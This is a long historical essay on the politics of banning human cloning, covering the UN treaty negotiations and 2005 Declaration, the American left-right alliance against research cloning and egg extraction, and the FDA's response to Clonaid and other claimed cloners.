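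By autumn the United States and Spain had a rival draft calling for a treaty against all human cloning and an immediate moratorium until it took effect. Much told the Sixth Committee that this "all-or-nothing approach" would help only irresponsible researchers, fraudulent doctors and obscure sects. Jonathan Huston of Liechtenstein argued that the Franco-German treaty would discourage unethical conduct in every state without encouraging it in any, since governments could still ban more than the treaty required. Sichan Siv replied for the United States that everyone thought reproductive cloning was wrong, but not everyone thought a ban on it alone would be acceptable or effective.

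According to the United Nations press release on that debate, delegates had also suggested compromises, including a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a temporary ban on research cloning, and a treaty with optional sections on research. The Netherlands proposed a five-year moratorium on research cloning, according to C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*. Most of the organised progressive groups in the United States wanted something close to the Dutch proposal. None of these suggestions won general support, and the committee put off its decision until 2003.

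Early in 2003 the Bundestag told the German government, a sponsor of the narrower treaty, to change its position. Many members objected that the treaty seemed to approve, at least indirectly, research that was a crime in Germany. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, the main critics were Greens and Christian Democrats, and many Social Democrats joined them. They wanted Germany and the rest of Europe to work with the United States and the Catholic countries for a total ban. This was the kind of left–right agreement on cloning that American campaigners were trying to build. The government stopped sponsoring the narrower treaty and said it favoured a worldwide total ban, but it would not support one that lacked consensus.

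Costa Rica and Belgium now took the lead. In April 2003 Costa Rica circulated a complete draft treaty against all human cloning, and by the autumn 45 states, including the United States, were sponsoring its proposal to begin negotiations on that basis. The treaty would still have let scientists clone DNA, tissues and animals. Belgium and 13 other states, among them Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, sponsored a text that would have required every state to ban reproductive cloning and to ban, place a moratorium on or regulate research cloning. The original Franco-German proposal had not mentioned research cloning, whereas Belgium's text would have given explicit approval to states that permitted it. In the Center's view, this helped to polarise the two sides. International scientific bodies had also begun to lobby for research cloning.

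### The vote of 6 November 2003

Before the committee could vote on either text, Iran moved to postpone the subject for two years. It was acting on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 mainly Muslim states. Iran relied on rule 116 of the Assembly's procedure, which allows a delegate to move to adjourn a debate. Two delegates may then speak for the motion and two against. Belgium and India supported it, and Belgium argued that a vote would only divide the committee and that science would have advanced by 2005. Uganda opposed the motion although it belonged to the Islamic group, and Spain objected that the rules let the committee adjourn a debate but not postpone an item for two years, according to a United Nations press release.

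The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. If one supporter had changed sides, it would have failed.

In the official roll call, thirty members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference voted for its motion to postpone and thirteen voted against, including Gambia, Guinea, Somalia and four Central Asian republics. The bloc was much looser than the Center for Genetics and Society described when it wrote that all the Islamic countries voted together except Uganda, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The European Union voted ten to five for postponement, with Austria, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain against. Most of Latin America also opposed it, but Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and Mexico were in favour. China, India, Japan, Indonesia and South Korea voted to postpone, while most of the small Pacific island states voted with the United States. Among African states, 18 voted for postponement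 and 21 against.

The motion to postpone suited governments on both sides. Britain and Singapore wanted to avoid a mandate that might outlaw research they permitted. France and Germany opposed such research but thought a quarrelsome negotiation would fail. Many other governments had not made up their minds. Arsanjani, who worked in the United Nations' legal office, explains that postponement also suited the Islamic group because its members had close relations with powerful states on both sides. Some members were also negotiating a treaty on nuclear terrorism, and insisting on consensus over cloning strengthened their claim to consensus in those talks.

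According to the Center, supporters of a total ban knew they had the votes to begin negotiations, but they never proved it. Costa Rica took a new draft to the full Assembly in December, and the British delegate said his government was "profoundly disappointed" at the attempt to overturn the committee's decision. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reported that the United States and Costa Rica then settled for a shorter delay, apparently because they had too few votes. On 9 December the Assembly agreed by consensus to discuss cloning again in 2004 instead of 2005.

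### Italy's compromise

President Bush asked the Assembly for a total ban in September 2004. By November more than 60 states were sponsoring Costa Rica's text and more than 20 were sponsoring Belgium's, according to The Washington Times (2004). But Arsanjani notes that Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew as sponsors of Costa Rica's text, and that Spain, with a new Socialist government, no longer appeared on the list. France had passed a law in August that banned both kinds of cloning, yet according to a United Nations (2004) press release, its delegate told the committee that it was co-sponsoring the Belgian draft. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* instead reports that France had taken its name off its own proposal and now advocated it only behind the scenes.

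Emyr Jones Parry, the British ambassador, said that his country would not help negotiate a total ban or sign one. The October debate otherwise repeated the arguments of the previous two years. Sudan's delegate opposed both kinds of cloning but said he was not willing to push his views on others. Several African delegations feared that researchers would seek eggs from poor women in developing countries. Britain replied that a bank of shared stem cell lines could match most patients, so scientists would need relatively few eggs.

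On 19 November, the day the committee was due to decide, Italy, which had firmly supported the total ban, proposed that the Assembly adopt a declaration instead of a treaty. Its draft called on states to prohibit attempts to create "human life" by cloning, but left unclear whether this included early embryos. According to The New Atlantis, the idea won broad support largely because a nonbinding text could leave the central dispute vague. Bishop Elio Sgreccia of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life called it "useless" because of that vagueness. The committee dropped both treaty drafts and asked a working group to finish the declaration in February.

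The working group could not agree on a text either. On 18 February 2005 the committee voted on a version that Honduras had introduced, and Belgium moved three amendments. The first, which passed, added a reference to a 1997 UNESCO declaration that describes reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The second, which failed, would have deleted the opening paragraph on protecting human life. The third would have rewritten the central paragraph to call first for a ban on reproductive cloning, and separately for a ban on other forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". It failed by three votes, with 42 abstentions, including Germany, Norway and Spain, and would have passed if four of the abstainers had voted for it.

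| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Sixth Committee | Postpone the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Refer to UNESCO's rejection of reproductive cloning | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Name reproductive cloning separately in the central paragraph | 52 | 55 | 42 |
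| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Recommend the Declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the Declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The committee's figures come from the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Turkey told the committee that the Islamic states had abstained, but several, including Saudi Arabia, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates, voted in favour. The official total for the Assembly's vote is 84 in favour, though the Center for Genetics and Society gives 87. Seven delegations said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes, which would have raised the official total to 91. By any of these counts, fewer than half of the 191 member states supported the Declaration.

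### The wording and what states did with it

In the Declaration, the Assembly calls on states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the sentence condemns all human cloning. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that", and then the sentence condemns only the forms that are incompatible with dignity and the protection of life, and each state can decide which ones are. Arsanjani points out that the French and Spanish versions use *dans la mesure où* and *en la medida en que*, which favour the second reading.

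South Africa's delegate took advantage of that reading, calling the language deliberately ambiguous and arguing that permitting research cloning was consistent with the Declaration because such research aims to protect human life. Britain still voted against the Declaration because the reference to "human life" might amount to a call for a total ban. Belgium's side had wanted to remove "human life" and include an unmistakable ban on reproductive cloning. The phrase "inasmuch as" was not in dispute, since Belgium had used it in its own amendment. Belgium's side got neither change in the operative paragraphs, and the only explicit mention of reproductive cloning is in the preamble, where Belgium added it. After four years of work, the Assembly had not plainly told states to ban reproductive cloning, the one practice that every government condemned.

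The Declaration has no legal force, because the Assembly can only recommend such measures to its members. Britain, India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Thailand said so when it was adopted, according to a United Nations (2005) press release, and Japan said it would not change its law. Other clauses call on states to pass legislation, to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, and to prevent the exploitation of women in the life sciences. The clause on women addressed a concern that feminists in the United States and delegates from Africa had both raised.

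Countries' votes on the Declaration often did not match their laws. Canada and Norway banned all cloning at home but voted against the Declaration, Canada because it thought the text ambiguous and Norway because it saw no merit in a nonbinding text that lacked consensus. The United States and Australia voted in favour, but the United States still had no federal ban, and Australia's parliament legalised research cloning 21 months later. Britain continued to license research cloning, as it had said it would.

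Supporters of the total ban still claimed a victory. Costa Rica's delegate called the Declaration a "historic step", and the American delegate described it as a step towards "a culture of life". Nigeria and Libya hoped it would lead to a full treaty. Catholic News Agency's *UN Adopts Pro-Life Declaration Against Human Cloning* quotes Austin Ruse, the president of C-Fam, as saying that the international community was "united in condemning all human cloning" and that the US Senate should take note. The article also misquotes the Declaration, leaving out "inasmuch", so that the text appears to condemn every form of cloning without qualification. Ruse's side had some reason to be satisfied, since it had defeated two of Belgium's three amendments and won the final vote by a wide margin. But the world was not united. The states that supported a total ban had asked for a treaty for three years and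 never got one, and the Senate did not pass a ban.

### Why there was no treaty

British diplomats blamed supporters of the Costa Rican text for asking too much. Adam Thomson, the deputy ambassador, told the Assembly in December 2003 that they had "effectively destroyed the possibility of action" on a ban that everyone wanted, as Worldwide Religious News' *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year* reported. They did prevent a ban, but the United States, at least, seems to have done so knowingly rather than by miscalculation. After the treaty drafts collapsed, a State Department spokesman called it a "moderate success" that the United Nations had taken no action to endorse cloning. The Bush administration preferred no treaty to one that permitted research cloning, just as American anti-abortion groups preferred no law to a reproductive-only ban. Some other opponents of research cloning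 disagreed, including Austria, which was willing to begin with a treaty on reproductive cloning, and Monaco, which was prepared to join a consensus on one.

Costa Rica blamed a small group of states that had rejected any mention of human life. Britain could fairly be called unwilling to compromise, since it announced in advance that it would sign nothing that unreasonably restricted its scientists. But its allies France and Germany revised their text twice, and Britain accepted an international duty to control research, which it had first wanted to leave entirely to domestic law. In October 2004 China withdrew its objection to having the treaty regulate research cloning. None of these concessions would have stopped a government from allowing research cloning, which was what mattered to the other side. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, some supporters of a total ban would have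 accepted wording in 2003 that allowed Britain, China, Singapore and Sweden to sign, but the United States would not. Delegates also suggested letting each country define "human being", as the Council of Europe had done in its 1998 protocol, but supporters of the total ban refused.

The committee's preference for consensus let any large group delay a treaty, and Germany, Sweden and Cyprus all insisted that a vote would ruin it. But the rules did not require consensus. Willson told the committee in October 2003 that "the convention, not consensus, was the goal", according to a United Nations press release, and her side was ready to use a majority if it had one. A majority could have started negotiations but could not have made Britain, China, Singapore or South Korea ratify the result, and those were among the countries where scientists were most likely to clone embryos. Each state's freedom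 to stay out of a treaty was therefore a greater obstacle than the preference for consensus, and the committee could not have removed it by changing its habits. That freedom protected research cloning more than reproductive cloning. The supporters of the narrower ban could have concluded a treaty among themselves, as the Council of Europe's members had, and let others join later, but they chose to wait for a universal one.

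Arsanjani explains the failure by arguing that international lawmaking stalls when negotiations "lose a secular tone". The debates contain plenty of evidence for this. Ethiopia's delegate said that human life began at conception and that killing embryos was killing human beings, and Sudan's delegate asked who would be willing to compromise on religious beliefs, according to the United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts* (2004). A government that holds Ethiopia's view cannot easily compromise.

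But religion does not predict who refused to compromise. The Islamic group, the only bloc organised around a religion, worked harder than most for a consensus. The German Greens opposed research cloning for reasons that had little to do with the Church. Singapore and Britain argued in secular terms and were no more willing to give way than the Vatican. Arsanjani's comparison with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights suggests a better explanation. Brazil wanted that text to say that people are created in the image of God. China objected, and the drafters settled on wording that let each delegation supply its own reasons. They could do this because they agreed on the rights and differed about their source. In the cloning talks the governments disagreed about the rule itself, so leaving out the reasons would not have helped.

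The deadlock also exposed a weakness in the strategy of starting with the part both sides agreed on. Opponents of research cloning would have had to trust that a second treaty would follow, and they had little reason to. The New Atlantis called the Franco-German position a "transparent ploy", which is unfair to Much, who had told an anti-abortion lobby that he shared its concern. The magazine was right, though, that the second treaty would not have had enough support. Britain and its allies wanted only a ban on reproductive cloning from the negotiations, and once they had it, their opponents would have had nothing to offer in return for limits on research.

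## What became of the alliance after 2003

The Senate never took up the total ban that the House passed in February 2003, so the allies had little left to lobby for in Washington. Their next fight was in California, where campaigners for embryonic stem cell research put a proposal on the November 2004 ballot.

### The campaign against Proposition 71

In 2001 President Bush limited federal money to 78 existing embryonic stem cell lines, of which only 19 were available to researchers by late 2004, according to Women's e-News' *California's Prop 71 Divides Debate on Stem Cells* (2004). California's Proposition 71 instead authorised $3 billion in state bonds for the research, created an agency to award the grants and wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution. The agency could fund research cloning but not work on reproductive cloning.

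Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)* lists Focus on the Family, the Catholic bishops' conference and the California Pro-Life Council among the measure's opponents. The Center for Genetics and Society and a new group called the Pro-Choice Alliance Against Prop 71 also opposed it. The Alliance argued that California would spend heavily on laboratories while millions of poor women in the state lacked basic health care, and that the measure could weaken safeguards against trade in embryos. The Center's *Assessment of Proposition 71* repeated its warning that someone could misuse research embryos to create cloned children.

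The progressives still disagreed with their allies about stem cells. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center said she wanted embryonic stem cell research expanded and thought Bush's restrictions were wrong, according to the Center's *Strange Bedfellows Opposing Stem Cell Measure*. Voters could only accept or reject the measure, so its opponents did not have to agree on an alternative.

California voters easily approved Proposition 71, the 2004 measure to fund stem cell research. But Nigel Cameron, who had signed the conservatives' letter to Bush in 2001 and now chaired the Center for Bioethics and Culture in Oakland, wrote in Christianity Today in December 2005 that the campaign against it was the "most tangible example" of collaboration between left and right. He compared it with the 2000 law against sex trafficking, which both Gloria Steinem and Charles Colson had supported. Cameron thought biotechnology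 could become the most significant of these partnerships, and also the hardest, because all its questions were related to abortion.

### From embryos to eggs

A scandal in South Korea gave the allies a new common cause. Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist at Seoul National University, had reported in 2004 that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made stem cell lines matched to individual patients. In November 2005 he admitted that two junior members of his team had provided eggs. Galpern and Darnovsky's *Eggs Versus Ethics* reports that a colleague of Hwang's had also paid women about $1,400 each. Three of the women told Korean television that they had desperately needed money, and two said that nobody had told them about the risks. The university's investigators then found that Hwang had fabricated his results. His team had collected more than two thousand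 eggs from over a hundred women without producing a stem cell line.

Cameron responded in the San Francisco Chronicle with Tina Stevens, a historian at San Francisco State University who supported abortion rights. *What California can learn from Korean cloning scandal* (Cameron and Stevens, 2005) urged the state to ban payment for research eggs and to wait for an independent study of the long-term effects of egg extraction. The blog California Stem Cell Report objected that the state's stem cell agency already barred such payments, and that the article referred to "human cloning" without mentioning that Proposition 71 forbade it. The second objection was only partly fair, because the measure banned only reproductive cloning.

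Judy Norsigian and Richard Doerflinger testified to a House subcommittee on 7 March 2006. Norsigian explained that women who provide eggs take drugs to suppress their ovaries and then other drugs to overstimulate them, which can cause large cysts, a dangerous build-up of fluid and, rarely, death. A woman at a fertility clinic runs the same risks, but she or another patient has a 10 to 40 per cent chance of having a baby. A woman who provides eggs for research gets no comparable benefit. Norsigian still wanted a moratorium on research cloning, this time until scientists had better safety data.

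Doerflinger (2006), in *Human Cloning and Embryonic Stem Cell Research After Seoul*, also condemned the treatment of women as "egg factories", but he asked for a permanent and complete ban. The biotechnology industry had told Congress in 2001 that treatments based on embryonic stem cells depended on cloning. Doerflinger argued that if this was right, the Korean failure had discredited the treatments too, and if it was wrong, Congress could ban cloning immediately and debate stem cells separately. This was a good answer to the industry's claim, but it was less effective against researchers who wanted cloned cells to study inherited diseases. Norsigian suggested, however, that they could do some of that work with embryos that clinics had tested and discarded.

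The scandal was strong evidence that researchers would exploit women if they needed many eggs, but it did not show which remedy was best. Doerflinger argued that regulation was not enough, because Hwang's team had ignored South Korean rules. Galpern and Darnovsky noted that the United States had no such rules and needed them.

The day after the hearing, on International Women's Day, feminists on both sides of the abortion debate launched a campaign called Hands Off Our Ovaries. Its main spokeswoman was Jennifer Lahl, a nurse who had founded the Center for Bioethics and Culture. Diane Beeson, a medical sociologist, was one of its prominent supporters on the left. The campaign wanted "a moratorium on egg extraction for research purposes" until women had enough information to give proper consent, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006). Egg extraction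 for fertility treatment would continue.

The earlier alliance had asked conservatives and progressives to support a bill about embryos, although they valued embryos differently. This campaign did not mention the embryo's status, and its demand was close to what Norsigian had wanted since 2001. But to reach that agreement, conservatives adopted an objection that scientists could overcome by making egg collection safer or finding a method that needed no eggs.

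#### Using the argument in elections and parliaments

In Missouri, opponents of the 2006 constitutional amendment that protected research cloning campaigned partly on the dangers of egg extraction. In a television advertisement scheduled for a World Series game, the actress Patricia Heaton warned that "low-income women will be seduced by big checks". Lahl predicted that the egg issue would make a difference. The amendment passed narrowly. The result was closer than in California, but Missouri is much more conservative, so the difference does not prove that the argument about eggs changed many votes.

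Focus on the Family reprinted progressives' statements about egg safety in a brochure, *Women's Voices Against Cloning*. Jesudason and Norsigian protested in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (*Groups' focus is safety of egg donors*, 2006) that the organisation's values were "diametrically opposed to ours". Anti-abortion groups had also presented Norsigian as a supporter of their bill in 2002, and although she could restate her position, she could not stop allies from quoting only the parts that suited them.

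In Australia, Women's Forum Australia and other groups launched their own version of the campaign in October 2006 to persuade members of parliament to keep the ban on research cloning (Franklin, 2006, *Clone threat to women*). Parliament lifted the ban two months later.

The campaigners' clearest success was in California, although research cloning remained legal there. Deborah Ortiz, a Democratic state senator who had championed stem cell research, and George Runner, a Republican, wrote a bill to limit payment for research eggs and strengthen consent. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed one version in 2005. The next year the Senate passed another by 34 votes to 1, according to California Stem Cell Report, and he signed it. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, which did not oppose research cloning, supported the bill (Center for Genetics and Society, *SB 1260 Fact Sheet*). Protecting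 women who provided eggs was much more popular than banning cloning, and politicians could support those protections without supporting a ban.

### What the participants said about working together

In early 2006 Lahl interviewed Beeson and Stevens about the partnership. Beeson had spent more than thirty years studying families who used prenatal testing, and she admired abortion opponents who kept to their principles after learning that a fetus was severely disabled. She also thought that genetic engineering might make social inequality a permanent part of human biology, and she considered this danger serious enough to justify working with anyone who would help prevent it.

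But other supporters of abortion rights disappointed Beeson. She said many feared that any challenge to the corporate use of embryos would weaken those rights by implying that embryos had some sanctity. Samuel Alito's appointment to the Supreme Court that winter had increased their anxiety. Some agreed with her in private but would not say so publicly, because being associated with abortion opponents might damage their reputations, careers or organisations' funding. She believed Canadian women were more critical of embryo cloning because their abortion rights were more secure.

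Stevens had the same experience. During the Proposition 71 campaign, journalists doubted that she and her colleagues "really" supported abortion rights and implied that they were fronting for the religious right. People on the left who worked with religious conservatives risked losing what she called "credibility capital".

Norsigian did not think that her two positions conflicted. In an essay for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, Cameron recalled that Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, asked Norsigian in 2001 how she could agree with abortion opponents. Norsigian replied that "the embryo isn't nothing" and that the case for abortion rights did not require it to be nothing. Her answer is coherent, because a woman's claim to control her pregnancy does not give a laboratory a claim to make embryos. Beeson's colleagues worried instead about how their opponents would use the concession.

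Cameron faced a milder problem on the right, since a conservative who opposed cloning risked little among other abortion opponents, whereas Beeson and Stevens repeatedly had to defend their loyalty. He called the progressives "co-belligerents", a term from the evangelical writer Francis Schaeffer for people who fight for the same cause without sharing a faith. The term let conservative Christians cooperate with Norsigian on cloning without accepting her views on abortion.

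In 2005 Cameron hoped that "something big has begun to shift", but mainstream progressives were organising against him. In Christianity Today's *Biopolitics* (2006) he complained that the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, was promoting "progressive" bioethics against "bioconservatives", even though many progressives agreed with conservatives about cloning and gene patents. BioEdge concluded from one of the think tank's seminars that American bioethics had split into nearly irreconcilable camps.

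### Stem cells without embryos

The main medical attraction of research cloning was the prospect of stem cells matched to a patient. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi in Kyoto found another possible way to make them. They used a virus to carry four genes into ordinary mouse cells, which then behaved like embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka named these cells induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to form any tissue of the body. His team and an American one did the same with human cells in November 2007, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

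The method met both sides' main objections because it destroyed no embryos and needed no eggs. A few days before the human results appeared, Ian Wilmut, who had led the cloning of Dolly, announced that he was giving up cloning in favor of the new technique, and told reporters that cloning had become obsolete (Scientific American's *Potent Alternative*). Anti-abortion groups welcomed his decision.

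Both wings of the alliance had urged scientists to try alternatives first, so they could claim some vindication. But Yamanaka's team found its four genes by studying which genes are active in embryonic stem cells. Its method therefore came partly from research that religious conservatives had opposed and Norsigian had supported.

The cells did not settle every dispute, because the inserted genes raised the risk of cancer and scientists still wanted embryonic stem cells for comparison. But few laboratories now had a reason to recruit women as egg donors for a procedure that had wasted more than two thousand eggs in Seoul.

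### Why the alliance faded

In 2009 Bart Stupak, an anti-abortion Democrat from Michigan, introduced another total ban, which never reached the House floor. Its cosponsors were 60 Republicans and only two other Democrats, according to The New Atlantis. Weldon's total ban had won 63 Democratic votes in 2001, but comparing those votes with Stupak's cosponsors exaggerates the decline, because members often vote for bills they have not sponsored. Cosponsorship fell too, from 103 for Weldon's 2005 bill, according to NIH's *The Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2005* (2006). Republicans had lost control of the House between 2005 and 2009, which left members with less reason to sponsor a bill unlikely to get a vote.

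The alliance's defeats changed its demands more than they divided its members. After the Senate deadlock and Proposition 71, the allies stopped concentrating on a national ban and called for a pause in egg collection. Some of them worked together more closely in 2006 than in 2002, when the two sides had mostly signed separate letters.

Pressure from the allies' own camps did more to keep the alliance small. Beeson and Stevens were describing their critics, and might have overstated how many people secretly agreed with them. But Planned Parenthood's behaviour fits their account. It took no position on the 2002 cloning bills. In 2006 it backed limits on egg payments, which it could do without opposing research or appearing to side with abortion opponents. No large national organisation on the left joined the campaign for a total ban.

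Induced pluripotent stem cells help explain why the alliance did not recover, though they arrived too late to explain its weakness in 2004 or 2006. Advanced Cell Technology's failed experiment had alarmed activists on the left and right in 2001, but the success of Mitalipov's team in 2013 did not revive the coalition. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, did introduce a total ban that year. Twelve years of sharper partisanship may have contributed, but the 2013 result also mattered less to patients, who no longer seemed to depend on cloning.

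### What survived

Progressive groups kept campaigning against egg sales without the alliance. In 2013 some abortion-rights groups and anti-abortion groups both opposed a California bill to let researchers pay for eggs, CapRadio reported, and Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. A similar bill became law in October 2019, although the Center for Genetics and Society and 17 other organisations opposed it. CounterPunch's *Risking Women's Health, While Widening the Door to Techno-Eugenics* (2019) lists Our Bodies Ourselves, Friends of the Earth and Black Women for Wellness among them. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 74 votes to none, so no Republican there voted against it.

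Opponents of surrogacy built a more durable partnership. Kathleen Sloan, then a board member of the National Organization for Women, met Lahl in 2011 at a Harvard screening of Lahl's film about egg donors. Sloan recalled in Public Discourse, a conservative online journal, that audience members from the fertility industry accused Lahl of hiding an anti-abortion agenda. Sloan stood up and said that she supported abortion rights and agreed with the film. She and Lahl then toured the country together, and in May 2015 they helped launch Stop Surrogacy Now, with 16 organisations and more than 100 individuals from 18 countries (Center for Bioethics and Culture). The campaign demanded an end to all surrogacy, paid or unpaid, so neither side had to compromise.

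American law, by contrast, became more permissive. Joslin (2020) explains in *Surrogacy and the Politics of Pregnancy* that feminist opposition helped produce bans on surrogacy in the 1980s and early 1990s, but every comprehensive state law since the mid-1990s has permitted and regulated it. One reason for the change was that some feminists had come to think that allowing surrogacy could serve liberty and equality.

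Jeremy Rifkin's forecast that biotechnology would pull both groups away from their old political partners was only partly right. Some activists did break with theirs. The groups that opposed the 2019 egg law fought a Democratic legislature and governor, and Sloan worked for years with an opponent of abortion. But they remained a minority within their own camps, and the parties did not realign around them. Rifkin underestimated how much abortion would still determine whom people trusted, even on proposals that had nothing to do with ending a pregnancy.

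Heritable genetic modification seemed the most promising issue for a renewed alliance, because both sides opposed it for similar reasons. In 2006 Stevens named it as an issue left and right could work on together. *Hands Off Our Ovaries* (Lahl, 2015) called for reviving the egg campaign to oppose "three-parent" embryos, which contain a small amount of DNA from a second woman's egg, and asked supporters to sign a European petition against altering the genes of human embryos. In 2019 Stevens warned that paying for eggs would help scientists edit embryos. These efforts involved some of the same people as in 2006, but they did not produce a coalition in Congress like the one that backed Weldon's bill.

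## Whether the cloning bans were enforced and whether they mattered

Reproductive cloning "has most likely never been used in humans", according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a law journal article on new fertility techniques. Campaigners for a ban wanted that result, but no cloned child has been born in the countries and American states without a ban either. A few people tried to clone a person, or said they did, and their cases help separate the effect of the laws from other causes.

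### The Food and Drug Administration's letter

The United States had no cloning statute to enforce, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on its power over medical experiments. In its *Letter about Human Cloning* (26 October 1998), the FDA told institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, that it had jurisdiction over any attempt to create a person by cloning. A researcher would have to file an investigational new drug application, which is required before testing an unapproved drug on people. The agency would refuse permission while "major unresolved safety questions" remained.

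This amounted to a ban that Congress had never voted on, and its legal basis was uncertain. The Center for Genetics and Society pointed out that the agency could consider safety and effectiveness but not ethics, so it would have had no reason to refuse a safe method of cloning. It was also unclear whether a cloned embryo was a drug. Lawyers who defended the agency compared cloning to gene therapy, which it already regulated, because both transfer genetic material into human cells. But cloning creates a new person rather than treating an existing patient. Kamenetsky reported in *Who controls clones?* that experts told the President's Council on Bioethics that the agency's claim might not survive in court.

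In March 2001 a House subcommittee questioned the FDA about Panos Zavos and Brigitte Boisselier, who had announced plans to clone a child. Zavos was a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky. Boisselier was a chemist who directed research at Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created humanity by cloning. In her testimony, Kathryn Zoon, an FDA official, rejected the claim that the country had no legal controls (Zoon 2001, *Oversight of Human Cloning Research*). But the agency had first written to Zavos and Boisselier that same week, months after they publicised their plans (Weiss 2001, *Scientists Testify on Human Cloning Plans*). Zavos said he would work abroad, beyond the agency's reach. Boisselier said her laboratory was in a state with no cloning law, and that she would ask her lawyer whether to accept the agency's authority.

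The agency's criminal investigators found the laboratory that spring in a rented room at an abandoned high school in Nitro, West Virginia. *For Clonaid, a Trail of Unproven Claims* (Kolata and Chang, 2003) describes what an agency official saw there. The equipment was excellent, because Mark Hunt, a lawyer, had bought it in the hope of cloning his son, who had died at ten months. But insects flew in through open windows, and the only researcher was a graduate student trying to extract eggs from cow ovaries. Hunt promised not to try to clone his son in the United States without permission, and later sold the equipment. Boisselier had to make a similar promise, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*, and Clonaid moved abroad. CNN (2001) reported that a federal grand jury had also subpoenaed her telephone records.

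The FDA used the authority it had claimed in its 1998 letter to end Clonaid's work in West Virginia, so The New Atlantis is too harsh when it writes that the letter led to no follow-up action. But the project had not progressed beyond cow ovaries, and no judge ever ruled on the agency's claim because Hunt and Boisselier both backed down.

### The claims of cloned babies

In December 2002 Boisselier announced that an American woman had given birth to a cloned girl called Eve. Clonaid later claimed five cloned babies in all. It promised a DNA test, then backed out after Bernard Siegel, a Florida lawyer, asked a court to appoint a guardian for Eve. It said the parents feared losing the child. Boisselier testified on 29 January 2003 that Eve was in Israel and that she had seen the girl only on video. The judge told her he was sceptical and dismissed the case because he had no jurisdiction, according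 to Reuters' *USA* (2003).

The Center for Public Integrity reported that the only evidence Clonaid offered was a photograph it gave to the Brazilian press, while it quoted Brazilian customers a discounted price of about $200,000 per clone. Robert Lanza of Advanced Cell Technology told the Los Angeles Times (2003), "I think we've all been had." Clonaid's own vice president told Kolata and Chang that the sect's leader had founded Clonaid as "a project to create controversy", and that for three years it had been only a post office box in the Bahamas.

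Severino Antinori, a fertility doctor in Rome, contradicted himself repeatedly. *Antinori Clones a Claim* (Shanks 2009) lists his announcements, including one pregnancy in April 2002, five by June, and a birth due in Belgrade in January 2003. In 2009 he said he had cloned three people nine years earlier, which would have been before he first predicted success. A former partner said he had "no clones, no laboratory and no doctors to help him".

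The Italian authorities took Antinori more seriously than most scientists did. When he pointed out that Italy had no law against cloning, parliament voted 385 to 3 to ratify the Council of Europe's ban, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Police opened an inquiry into him around the end of 2002 at the health minister's request, and he threatened a hunger strike over it (Fox News, *Italian Authorities Probing Alleged Cloning Doctor*).

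Zavos made the most credible claim. The Progress Educational Trust's *Human clone claims met with scepticism* reports that he announced in London in 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but gave no evidence. In *Fertility expert*, Connor (2009) reported that Zavos said he had created 14 cloned embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women, none of whom had a viable pregnancy. His patients came from Britain, America and the Middle East. Peter Williams, a documentary maker, filmed the work and vouched for it, but he was not an independent scientist, and a film cannot prove that an embryo carries a donor's DNA. The laboratory was secret and probably in a Middle Eastern country that had no ban, whereas transferring the embryos in Britain would have been a crime.

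No authority is known to have prosecuted anyone for cloning a person or trying to. The nearest case was in South Korea, where a court gave Hwang Woo-suk a suspended sentence in 2009 for embezzling research money and buying eggs illegally. Clonaid and Antinori produced no child for prosecutors to investigate, and Zavos chose a place where his work was apparently legal. Richard Doerflinger had warned the Senate that someone could secretly place a cloned embryo in a patient at an ordinary fertility clinic. Nobody is known to have tried this, so it is unclear whether the police could have detected it.

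### What counts as a clone

A prosecutor would also have to prove that the accused had made a clone as the law defines one. American bills usually defined cloning by its technique. Andy Harris's 2013 bill defined the offence as putting the nuclear material of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed or inactivated. Canada's 2004 Act defines a clone by the origin of its genes, as an embryo with a full double set of chromosomes that came from a single person, fetus or embryo, living or dead. The New Atlantis notes that this definition also covers splitting an embryo to make twins, which Harris's wording does not.

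Defining cloning by technique makes it clear to scientists exactly what is illegal and leaves other stem cell research alone, an advantage for a bill that needed votes from supporters of that research. But the definition fails if someone finds another way to make a copy. In 2009 Chinese scientists grew whole mice from reprogrammed skin cells, the induced pluripotent stem cells that had made research cloning less attractive. They injected the cells into mouse embryos whose own cells could form little more than a placenta. They did not remove a nucleus from an egg, so a person made this way would not be a clone under Harris's bill. Canada's definition would probably cover such a person, because it depends on where the chromosomes came from.

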